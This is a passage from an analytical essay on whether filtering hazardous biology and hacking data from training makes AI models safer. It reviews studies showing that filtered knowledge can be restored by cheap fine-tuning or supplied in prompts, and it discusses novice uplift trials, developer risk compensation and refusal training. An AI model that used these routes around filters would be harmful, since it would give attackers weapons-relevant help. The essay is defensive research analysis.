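Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter, but their comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model never trained on DNA sequences, suggests a more cautious reading. With the same probes, Evo 2's mutation score was 52.8% higher than Llama's, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. Llama thus reached nearly two-thirds of Evo 2's score with no particular knowledge of viral DNA, presumably because the probe learned a good deal from the measurements themselves. The remaining third is better evidence that Evo 2 had learned something, perhaps from the genomes of organisms and viruses that the filter allowed.

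Evo 2 also has no unfiltered version for comparison. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on excluded viral genomes in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering. BioRiskEval has the same problem, because its baseline had to be a different kind of model trained on different data. These experiments show that fine-tuning improves Evo 2 on viruses quickly and cheaply, but they cannot show how much of the lost ability it restores.

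### The disappointing result from gpt-oss

Most of the successes with text come from models that researchers built to study filtering. The evidence is less favorable for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a commercial product. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to estimate the greatest harm an attacker could do with such a model. Casper and colleagues cite this research as finding the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective.

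The reason is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues describe extensive fine-tuning attacks without giving the number of examples or steps, so nobody can compare the result with the 10,000-step test. Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering can prevent a model from gaining technical abilities, but that its success depends on how the developer does it.

Several explanations are possible. OpenAI's filter may have let through too much of the relevant text. The larger of the two gpt-oss models also has roughly 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a more capable model may learn more from whatever a filter misses or reconstruct more from related science. Developers can build a better filter, but if model size is the reason, tests on small models would overstate how well filtering works on large ones. Until somebody trains filtered and unfiltered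 versions of a model that large and publishes the details, developers have no firm basis for assuming that the *Deep Ignorance* result applies to their own products.

### When restoration is cheap

Training the missing knowledge back in costs least when the data is public and the model is small. Viral protein sequences are public, and biological models tend to be much smaller than leading language models. Under these conditions, someone who knows how to fine-tune a model can undo the filter for less than $100. This is even easier if the filter removed only a narrow topic, because data on close relatives of the removed material may be enough.

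Larger models cost more to retrain, but perhaps not enough to stop a well-funded group. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 on the same 305 million tokens would cost about 400 times as much as the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, or roughly $20,000. The cost could be lower if the model uses only part of its parameters for each token, or higher if it needs more text to relearn the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. A cost of $20,000 would certainly stop most hobbyists, who would also need access to enough processors to hold the model.

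Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train withheld material back into a closed model for trusted users without starting from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but quite expensive for an adversary. One difference is that the developer already has the material, while an attacker who can afford the processors may not.

Restoring the missing knowledge should cost the most where only an expert could assemble the withheld data, but there is much less evidence for this. These experiments all used existing data for fine-tuning, so none measured the cost of assembling a hazardous dataset from scratch.

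## Supplying the missing knowledge while the model runs

An attacker can supply the knowledge a filtered model lacks by putting it in the prompt. A language model computes its answer from both its weights and the prompt, and filtering the training data affects only the weights. For example, if a user pastes in a contract signed that morning and asks which clause covers late delivery, the model will usually find it, even though the contract wasn't in its training data. Researchers call this ability *in-context learning*. It requires no fine-tuning, so the attacker needs only the text and a way to run the model.

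A prompt can include a lot of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The biology papers used in the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning attack averaged about 6,200 tokens, so around 160 of them would fit into one prompt. That is less than 1% of the collection, but an attacker with a particular problem may not need the rest. An *agent*, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a search engine, can also fetch more papers as it goes.

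### An open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use biology they had never learned. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 abstracts from the collection of biology papers and had it write 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question was supposed to have one correct answer that an expert would know from memory. Non-experts were meant to find the questions trivial if they had the abstract and hard otherwise. The team then tested its models "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

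The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book questions but nearly matched the unfiltered baseline when the prompt included abstracts containing the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best answers draw on both the prompt and the weights, which would explain the small remaining gap. Circuit breaking kept models from using the abstracts, but fine-tuning undid this.

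The setup favored the attacker because, as the team points out, it resembles a search tool that always returns the right passage and nothing misleading. The questions were also designed to be easy once the abstract was visible, so a high score shows that a filtered model can pick a fact out of a paragraph of virology, not that it could plan an experiment from twenty papers that disagree. On the other hand, these were small models with no instruction training. A larger one should make better use of what it reads, so this weakness of filtering probably gets worse as models improve.

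### What remains when a concept is gone

In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already argued that removed knowledge can return this way. They call it *ununlearning* when a prompt brings removed or never-learned knowledge into a model. In their example, a model that must not discuss tigers has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes everything about tigers, but a user can still explain that a tiger is a big striped cat. The model can then reason about tigers again because it kept the concepts of size and stripes for zebras.

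In symbols, if M is the original model and M′ is the model without the material X, then

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

With the right prompt, M′ handles questions on X about as well as M does. The argument applies even if removal is perfect and M′ behaves as if it had never trained on X. A perfectly filtered model has never trained on X, so the argument still applies however accurate the filter is.

Shumailov and colleagues offer no experiment, and their example may make the attack look easier than it is. Defining a tiger takes one line, while restoring a field of virology could take hundreds of pages that the attacker has to find. An attacker who supplies the knowledge in the prompt avoids most of the computing and skill otherwise needed to restore it, but still needs the data.

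Supplying the knowledge in a prompt also makes the attack available to more people. Fine-tuning usually requires access to the weights, whereas anyone with an account can paste text into a model hosted by its developer. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will still have to screen what users send and what the model replies.

### Why Anthropic does not rely on filtering

A developer could remove size and stripes as well, but that would leave the model with much less information about zebras. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, described a similar dilemma in an early 2026 post on X explaining why the company had decided not to use filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons.

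Wei acknowledged that if a model knew little about such weapons, the company could worry less about users tricking it or thieves stealing its weights. But removing only the text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do, and removing more had mixed results. He thought further research could have improved on this, but probably only by taking out a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists.

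Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on what they remember. Anthropic had tried to filter for this too, but the result gave too little assurance against misuse. He left open whether filtering might suit other threats, especially where the text has few legitimate uses.

Anthropic has since repeated part of this reasoning in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which presents the removable modules of Roland and colleagues and calls filtering "a blunt instrument". It adds that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, a problem that would also affect the modules.

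All this is compatible with the more encouraging result of Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which Chen and colleagues removed a third of a model's accuracy above chance on a multiple-choice test without significant side effects. Anthropic applied a different standard when it tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, asking whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make such weapons. A model could lose a third of its accuracy above chance and still give that help, especially if it can look up the missing information.

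Kyle O'Brien replied that Wei's account was useful but left out too much to settle the matter. He wanted to know whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages, and how much neighboring knowledge its models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. He also asked what had replaced the removed documents. In his own project, adding extra general biology had restored most of the harmless knowledge that had been lost. Wei hadn't said whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic agent tasks, or whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

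These questions matter because a crude filter could produce the results Wei reported, missing dangerous text when set narrowly and discarding useful science when set broadly. O'Brien's own filtered models had avoided both problems, though only on multiple-choice tests and at a small scale. He agreed that simple filters would struggle to be precise.

O'Brien also questioned how much filtering would hold back science, since perhaps only a few scientists need the dangerous part of the subject. He suggested giving nearly everyone the filtered model and training the withheld data back into a copy for registered biologists. One objection in Anthropic's post is that filtering forces a developer to train a separate model for each set of abilities. O'Brien's suggestion partly answers this, because the two versions would share most of their training.

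None of O'Brien's questions affects Wei's point about tools. A better filter makes the model more ignorant but removes nothing from the internet. Developers collect much of their training text from public web pages, so an agent can still find a good deal of what they filter out. The open-book test that O'Brien helped design is good evidence for Wei's view.

### Could a person run the same search?

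O'Brien and colleagues gave one reason not to worry in a footnote to their 2025 paper. If an attacker can connect a model to a search tool, the attacker could also use the search tool directly, so the model probably adds little. The argument concerns *uplift*, the improvement that a model brings over what people can do without it:

uplift = chance of success with search and the model − chance of success with search alone

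The footnote's argument in effect depends on uplift being close to zero when the model has to look everything up. O'Brien took this back in autumn 2026, writing that he had given too much weight to "the chatbot era of Summer 2025". Although he knows how to program, he gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that runs his experiments day and night.

A search engine helps mostly with finding papers, which is often the easy part. The reader then has to understand each paper, combine it with others that may use different materials or contradict it, and work out what went wrong when the result doesn't match.

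Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had internet access with novices who also had leading AI models from 2025. The tasks could all be done on a computer, and participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest ones. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The table shows some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

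| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solving practical problems in virology | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| A biology programming task | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| A long virology task, with the key paper supplied | 0.582 | 0.534 |

On the virology problems, the novices with AI also did better than experts, who scored 0.222 with the internet but no AI. So the ability to search differs from the ability to use what one finds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI access made participants much more likely to correct major errors, and they suspect that this explains more of the improvement than explanations or information gathering do. Only 12% of participants thought error detection was the most useful kind of help, while 35% chose conceptual explanations, the most popular answer.

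The last row of the table seems to support the footnote. When everyone received the key paper, the AI group did no better than the other group. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the task no longer involved finding the right literature. If so, the models helped mainly with finding literature and added little to a person's reading of the paper. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, some models refused to help, and the participants received the paper but the models did not. The result is therefore too unreliable to show that AI adds little once a person has the right text.

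A bigger difficulty is that these commercial models presumably already had a good deal of virology knowledge. Part of the uplift they gave novices may have come from that knowledge, which a filter would try to remove, and part from skills in reading and reasoning, which it would leave. Measuring the two separately would take three groups of novices: one with search alone, one with search and a filtered model, and one with search and the same model unfiltered. The difference between the last two groups would show how much protection filtering gives against someone who can look things up. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison.

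The multiple-choice and written tests also had only ten participants, who alternated between working with and without AI. The uplift on these tests is probably too large to be due to chance, but ten people are a small sample of the novices who might misuse a model.

O'Brien's agents raise a different problem for the footnote. O'Brien already has the knowledge to run his experiments, so the agents mostly give him labor. A person could read several hundred papers and try every promising idea, but few people have the time. An agent can do much of this work overnight, and if its weights lack some of the knowledge, it has to do some extra reading.

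### Working out what nobody supplied

A model might also reconstruct the missing knowledge without being given the text. The reader who asked O'Brien about a compact device that releases a lot of energy accepted that models in 2025 were poor at this, but he expected more capable ones to do better. Shumailov and colleagues use a similar example, in which a user describes a bomb under another name. Such reconstruction differs from the inferences that models make during training because the model can reason step by step while it answers, and can check and revise its work.

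Some missing facts follow from others that a filter has to leave in place. A model that knows algebra can derive a formula it has never seen, and removing algebra to prevent this would ruin the model for engineers. Other facts come from experiments. One sample question from WMDP-Bio is about which mutations researchers observed when a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Reasoning can suggest candidates, but somebody had to run the experiment to find the answer.

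A harmless example shows how much an experimental result can narrow a search. Suppose a company wants to know which two changes would let a detergent enzyme survive hot water. If the enzyme is a chain of 500 amino acids and each can be replaced by 19 others, there are about 45 million possible pairs of changes. A model that could rule out 99.9% of them by reasoning would still leave about 45,000 to test, while a published paper that reports the right pair would leave only that one. More capable models will shorten the list, perhaps to a length that a small laboratory could manage, but someone will still have to test the candidates to find out which is right.

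The people who first worked out how to make every existing weapon had no textbook, but they did have laboratories, test ranges and many failures to learn from. Their success shows that these discoveries are possible, but it is weak evidence that a sufficiently intelligent model could make them by thinking alone.

### Facts that need an experiment

By late 2026 agents can run some experiments themselves, mainly those that take place inside a computer. O'Brien's agents, for example, can write a program, run it, read the result and try again without waiting for anybody. Anthropic describes how Matthew Schwartz, a professor, let Claude look for problems suited to its abilities and went on to build a toolkit for exact calculations, which he now uses with experts in several sciences. This is evidence that AI can contribute to new research. But neither example needed a laboratory, so neither shows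 that a model could find out how a virus behaves in an animal.

The difference makes hacking harder to filter than biology. If an agent doesn't know how a program handles a malformed file, it can run the program and find out within seconds. This may help explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability, but Moonshot hadn't filtered the original pretraining data, so we can't tell from this result how much the model rediscovered.

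Laboratory biology gives slower feedback, and the best evidence there comes from people instead of AI agents. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a set of tasks over eight weeks. The tasks represented the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

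AI did help people get started. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that point. It also seemed to help with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The models helped less with assembling DNA, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

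So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable.

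If the low estimates are right, filtering would have made little difference to these participants, because it can remove only help that the model would otherwise have given. Those who benefited from AI did so mostly in the early steps of choosing a method and identifying the materials. A filtered model with a search engine might also help with those steps, since published protocols cover them, but neither kind of model could do physical work such as pipetting.

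That limit depends on people doing the laboratory work. Anthropic built an index of US job tasks and found that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical ones, mostly in limited settings, but only 0.3% at a competitive cost. If an agent could order cheap tests from an automated laboratory, it could measure some of the facts that a filter had removed. Keeping those facts out of the agent's training data would then only delay an attacker and make them pay for the tests.

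## Whether developers relax other safeguards on filtered models

A filtered model can still use hazardous text it finds or receives, so it still needs refusals, screening and monitoring. Critics fear that developers will relax these safeguards once they believe a model contains nothing dangerous. Researchers have debated this kind of reaction, called risk compensation, for half a century, mostly in relation to car safety.

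### Seat belts and careless driving

The first US car safety rules, in 1966, required seat belts and other devices in all vehicles. Engineering studies implied annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that changes in drivers' behavior had almost completely offset this benefit. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars, but there were more pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer took more risks. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens with the result Peltzman was most confident of, that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

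If 120 people would have died without the devices for every 100 who die with them, the devices make an average crash one-sixth less deadly. Leaving pedestrians aside, a 20% increase in crashes would cancel that gain, because 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. Peltzman thought a driver could reasonably give up some extra safety for a faster trip.

Later studies found a smaller reaction. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found signs that drivers compensated, but the devices appeared to save far more lives than were lost to the extra risk-taking. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the government's estimate, but no significant support for risk compensation. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his paper "a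 primitive piece of work" that he would ask a student to redo, and said his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the reaction in particular cases.

Research on other kinds of protection is just as divided. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) reviews helmet studies, including one in which helmets did not affect cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used phone location data to compare Americans' movements before and after local mask orders. People under an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and went to restaurants more often, though it was unclear whether this increased infections overall. A Dutch study, *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation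 behavior*, reached the opposite conclusion about behavior.

If AI developers react as most drivers seem to, they will relax other safeguards enough to lose part of the safety that filtering adds, but not all of it. But drivers differ from developers in two ways. A reckless driver may be killed, which limits how much risk the driver will accept, while the victims of a misused model would mostly be people outside the company. Road deaths are also common enough for economists to notice when a safety rule isn't working, whereas a developer that relaxes its safeguards too far might see no sign of it for years.

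### More guards, less security

The management of a nuclear plant may be a better comparison for an AI company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. One of his reasons was that any new guard might be working for the attackers, and one such guard could defeat the whole force. His other two reasons, shirking and overcompensation, concern how people behave when they know others are also protecting them.

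People shirk when they assume that others will do the job. The design researcher Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that having so many reviewers helped the mistake get through. Staff who decide how strict to make a classifier can shirk in the same way, as can testers who assume that the filtering team has dealt with biology. Overcompensation is a separate problem, which happens when managers feel secure enough to take on more dangerous work.

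Sagan's argument depends heavily on how much the guards shirk. In his model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that it was more plausible to multiply each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 instead. If e is the chance that one guard stops an attack, and n guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

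1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to both assumptions.

| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, security peaks at two guards and then collapses, while under Bunn's, extra guards soon waste money but do little harm. Bunn pointed out that there were no public data on how strong the effect is, so theory alone could not show which assumption was closer to the truth.

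Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. He assumed that when a force is 20% larger than necessary, each guard works at 70% of full effectiveness, which makes the larger force weaker than one of the right size. But the simulated managers kept hiring whenever security fell short, so shirking alone wasted guards without making security backfire. Overcompensation alone didn't make it backfire either. The managers opened more dangerous facilities as security improved and hired more guards to protect them, which left little in reserve if an attacker got help from inside.

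An added protection can also weaken existing ones by using up resources, even if nobody becomes overconfident. Bunn lists three ways this could happen at a nuclear plant: existing guards could tire from working longer hours, managers could rush background checks on new recruits, and companies could hold down pay to limit the cost of a larger force. Interviews with guards and other sources suggested that all three had happened at some American plants after 2001. Filtering could similarly take a safety team's staff and money away from refusal training and monitoring.

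Adding guards can also make the existing ones more effective. Some guards told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. Filtering might similarly make screening easier. If a model can give dangerous help only after a user supplies the missing text, a classifier could concentrate on requests that contain long technical passages.

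### How a low score can remove a duty

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that link the safeguards on a model to its abilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy models that reach the "High" threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Models that reach the higher "Critical" threshold also require safeguards during development. A model below High triggers neither rule. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

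The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked in much the same way. Anthropic could deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". A model that had passed a threshold needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". O'Brien and colleagues quote its documentation for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the company warned that revisions over the next few months might produce a model that reached the level for helping novices cause harm.

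These thresholds now matter outside the companies too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate document that borrows from its Preparedness Framework to explain how the company's practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

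Linking safeguards to ability is sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model that can't help anyone do harm, but it causes a problem just below the threshold. For example, a company might require strict safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous assistance. A filter that lowers a model's score from 80 to 60 makes it much less dangerous, but the company must still apply the strict safeguards. The requirement no longer applies if a filter lowers the score from 51 to 49, although the model is almost as dangerous as before. A developer that wants to avoid strict safeguards therefore has the strongest reason to filter models that score just above the threshold, even if filtering barely reduces the danger.

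Anthropic guards against this by requiring a margin ("sufficiently far away"), but how well that works depends on the test. A model may score far below the threshold when answering from memory and much closer to it when it can search the internet, so the company needs to test the model with the tools that users will have. If it plans to publish the model's weights, it also needs to test what the model can do after fine-tuning.

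GovAI reports that Anthropic released a substantially revised policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has chapters on risk reports and their external review, and deals with the ASL levels in an appendix. A risk report can cover the filter together with the model's other safeguards, which may reduce the temptation to aim for a score just under a threshold. This approach also gives the company more room to argue that a filter justifies lighter safeguards.

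Customers can press a developer to relax safeguards even where no rule changes. Biology students and doctors get annoyed when a model refuses an ordinary question about influenza, and some of them will switch to a competitor. Norman thinks the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat safety measures that get in their way, for instance by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. Staff who ask for fewer refusals to make a model useful could be equally well-meaning. They also have a good argument when the model is filtered, because refusing seems pointless if the model has no dangerous information to give.

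A developer may also test a filtered model less thoroughly, which is the hardest of these reactions to correct. If a filter misses most hazardous documents in Russian, the model could still do badly on an English test, and the company might then cancel its more expensive tests, including the one that would have revealed the mistake. American nuclear regulators deal with a similar problem by holding exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a plant. Bunn recommended that exercises to measure shirking be designed by people independent of the guard force, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own shirking could undermine security. An AI company could likewise ask outside testers to attack a filtered model as hard as they would attack an unfiltered one.

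### The break-even point

How much relaxation can a developer afford before a filtered model becomes more dangerous than the unfiltered one would have been? Let f be the share of dangerous attempts that get past the filter, meaning that the filtered model could still give the necessary help. Let s be the share that the other safeguards let through before anyone relaxes them, and s′ the share they let through afterwards. Without a filter, a share s of attempts succeeds. With one, the share is f × s′, so filtering lowers the risk only if

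f × s′ < s, or equivalently s′ < s ÷ f

Suppose that 40% of attempts get past the filter and the other safeguards let through 10% of those that reach them. If the developer changes nothing else, filtering reduces successful attempts from 10% to 4%. If the other safeguards weaken until they let through 15%, then 6% of attempts succeed, which is still an improvement. At 25%, filtering has no net benefit, because 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and above 25% the filtered model is more dangerous than the unfiltered one. Peltzman's result for cars follows the same arithmetic, with 5/6 in place of 0.4.

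| Share that gets past the filter (f) | Successful attempts if nothing else changes | Value of s′ at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 4% | 25% |
| 10% | 1% | 100% |

All these numbers are illustrative. The first row corresponds to the filter that lowers a score from 51 to 49, assuming the chance of success is proportional to the score. Almost any relaxation of other safeguards would cancel the benefit of such a weak filter. The filter in the last row is so strong that the developer could remove every other safeguard and be no worse off than before.

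The formula also shows that relaxing a safeguard is not always a mistake. In the middle row, a developer that lets s′ rise from 10% to 15% still gets a safer model, with fewer needless refusals. But it is a mistake to relax safeguards without knowing f, which is hard to determine. A WMDP-Bio score doesn't provide it, because a filter that removes a third of a model's correct answers doesn't necessarily stop a third of attacks. The value of f also varies with the attacker. Someone who asks questions from a phone may get no useful help from a filtered model, while someone who pastes in the right papers gets past the filter nearly every time. As more people use models that search for themselves, f rises and developers can safely relax other safeguards less.

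The calculation assumes that an attempt that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the remaining safeguards. It also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a developer that trusts its filter might open the model to more people, much as Ghaffarzadegan's managers opened more facilities. If the number of dangerous attempts doubles, the break-even value of s′ in the middle row falls from 25% to 12.5%.

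Developers relax safeguards the most when they publish a model's weights, because users can then remove the refusals and run the model without screening. That puts s′ close to 100%. If a company would otherwise have kept the model on its own servers, with safeguards that let through 10% of attempts, it would need a filter that stops more than 90% of attempts to reduce the risk, including attempts by people who fine-tune the model. If the company would have published the weights anyway, s was already close to 100%, and any filter that stops some attempts is an improvement. Whether filtering has led a developer to take more risk therefore depends on what it would have done without the filter.

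### What developers have done so far

Nobody appears to have measured whether developers relax other safeguards on filtered models. That would require comparing a company's safeguards on a filtered model with those on a similar unfiltered one, and companies rarely publish enough about either. The available evidence comes from a few releases.

Developers of biological models have relied on filtering the most. Maiwald and colleagues call it "the safeguard of choice" for these models, which, like the DNA model Evo 2, are typically released with open weights. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins from its training data. They found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

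The developers of these models relied heavily on one safeguard, but this is weak evidence of risk compensation. Evo 2 and the ESM models process biological sequences rather than ordinary language, so they could not have refused requests in conversation. The main alternatives were to restrict access to the models or not to release them. Filtering reduced the risk if the developers would have published the weights anyway. It may have increased the risk if it persuaded them to publish weights they would otherwise have withheld, especially since Maiwald and colleagues found that reversing such filters takes few resources.

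OpenAI used both filtering and adversarial testing before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, which is a more severe test than most developers apply to unfiltered models. It still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. The decision to publish the weights was irreversible and rested partly on this finding that gpt-oss fell short of High, which shows how much can depend on a threshold.

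Kimi K3.1 Pro also provides little evidence that developers relax other safeguards on filtered models. Moonshot AI removed hacking data from the later stages of training and then published the weights, but it had already published the weights of Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro was based. The company was evidently willing to release a model openly without the filter.

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a developer keeping its other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues list the model's documentation among company publications that mention filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. According to an informal account, Anthropic hoped that filtering would keep the model below the ASL-3 threshold. The company still applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution because, according to O'Brien and colleagues, it "could not rule out" that the model could give novices significant help with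 weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

The burden of proof prevented risk compensation with Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic did not have to show that the model was dangerous before strengthening its safeguards. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have avoided the stricter protections with a filter that made the test results ambiguous.

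These examples come mostly from companies that publish their safety policies and expect outsiders to read them. A company that dropped its monitoring because it trusted a filter would have no reason to announce it. The examples so far show that developers can filter a model and still protect it in other ways, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

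Filtering may make one safeguard harder to build, even for a developer that intends to keep them all. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that removing toxic text sometimes made their models easier to trick. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues also found that Maini's filtered models were vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behavior.

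The distinction between propensities, such as being abusive, and precise technical knowledge doesn't settle whether a model that knows no virology can learn to refuse questions about it. Refusing is a propensity, but it depends on recognizing the subject.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* includes an experiment on this question, again with medicine as a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford took 1.8-billion-parameter models that they had already trained to chat and fine-tuned them to refuse common health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests on other subjects normally. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds, using Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals. They repeated the training three times with different random starting points.

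| How the developer filtered medicine | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced medical tokens with a placeholder | About twice as many as the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Left medical tokens visible but did not train the model to predict them | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | Almost none |
| Removed whole documents | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Nearly as often as health questions |

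Replacing tokens therefore made refusal training work better, while removing documents left a model that could hardly tell what to refuse. The second result is more worrying because O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic's 2025 team both filtered whole documents. A model that refuses ordinary requests almost as often as forbidden ones would be unpleasant to use, so its developer would be under pressure to reduce refusals. The s′ term in the break-even formula could then rise even if nobody had decided that the filtered model needed less protection.

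Rathi and Radford think a model trained with placeholders learns to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. It has seen very little medical text, so it can separate medicine from everything else without understanding medicine. Toxic language is different because it consists largely of ordinary words, which a filtered model has seen many times in other contexts. To check this explanation, they tested whether simple classifiers could identify a text's subject from the models' internal signals. The filtered models were only slightly worse than the unfiltered one at separating medicine from other subjects, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

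A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse all questions about a missing subject, but probably not to refuse only the dangerous ones. If the filter removed all of virology, the model might refuse a nurse's question about vaccination as well as a question about how to make a virus more infectious. A narrow filter would reduce this problem because the model would have learned the safe part of the subject.

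The experiment also used short questions like those people type into a search engine, with no medical text to help the model answer. If the model refuses because a subject looks unfamiliar, an attacker might weaken its refusals by pasting in several papers on the subject, which would also give it the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford's refusal test doesn't show whether this would work, and their models were much smaller than commercial ones.

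Developers have a reason to train refusals even if a filter works perfectly. When Rathi and Radford let their filtered models answer health questions, some of the replies were fluent and false. One suggested that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. If a developer drops refusals because a filtered model lacks dangerous knowledge, the model could mislead many honest users about the subject filtered out of its training data.

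## Filtering as one layer of defense in depth

Defenders of filtering accept many of these criticisms, which is why O'Brien and colleagues recommended it as one of several layers of defense. Their advice is sound only if the other layers still work where the filter fails.

### Slices with holes

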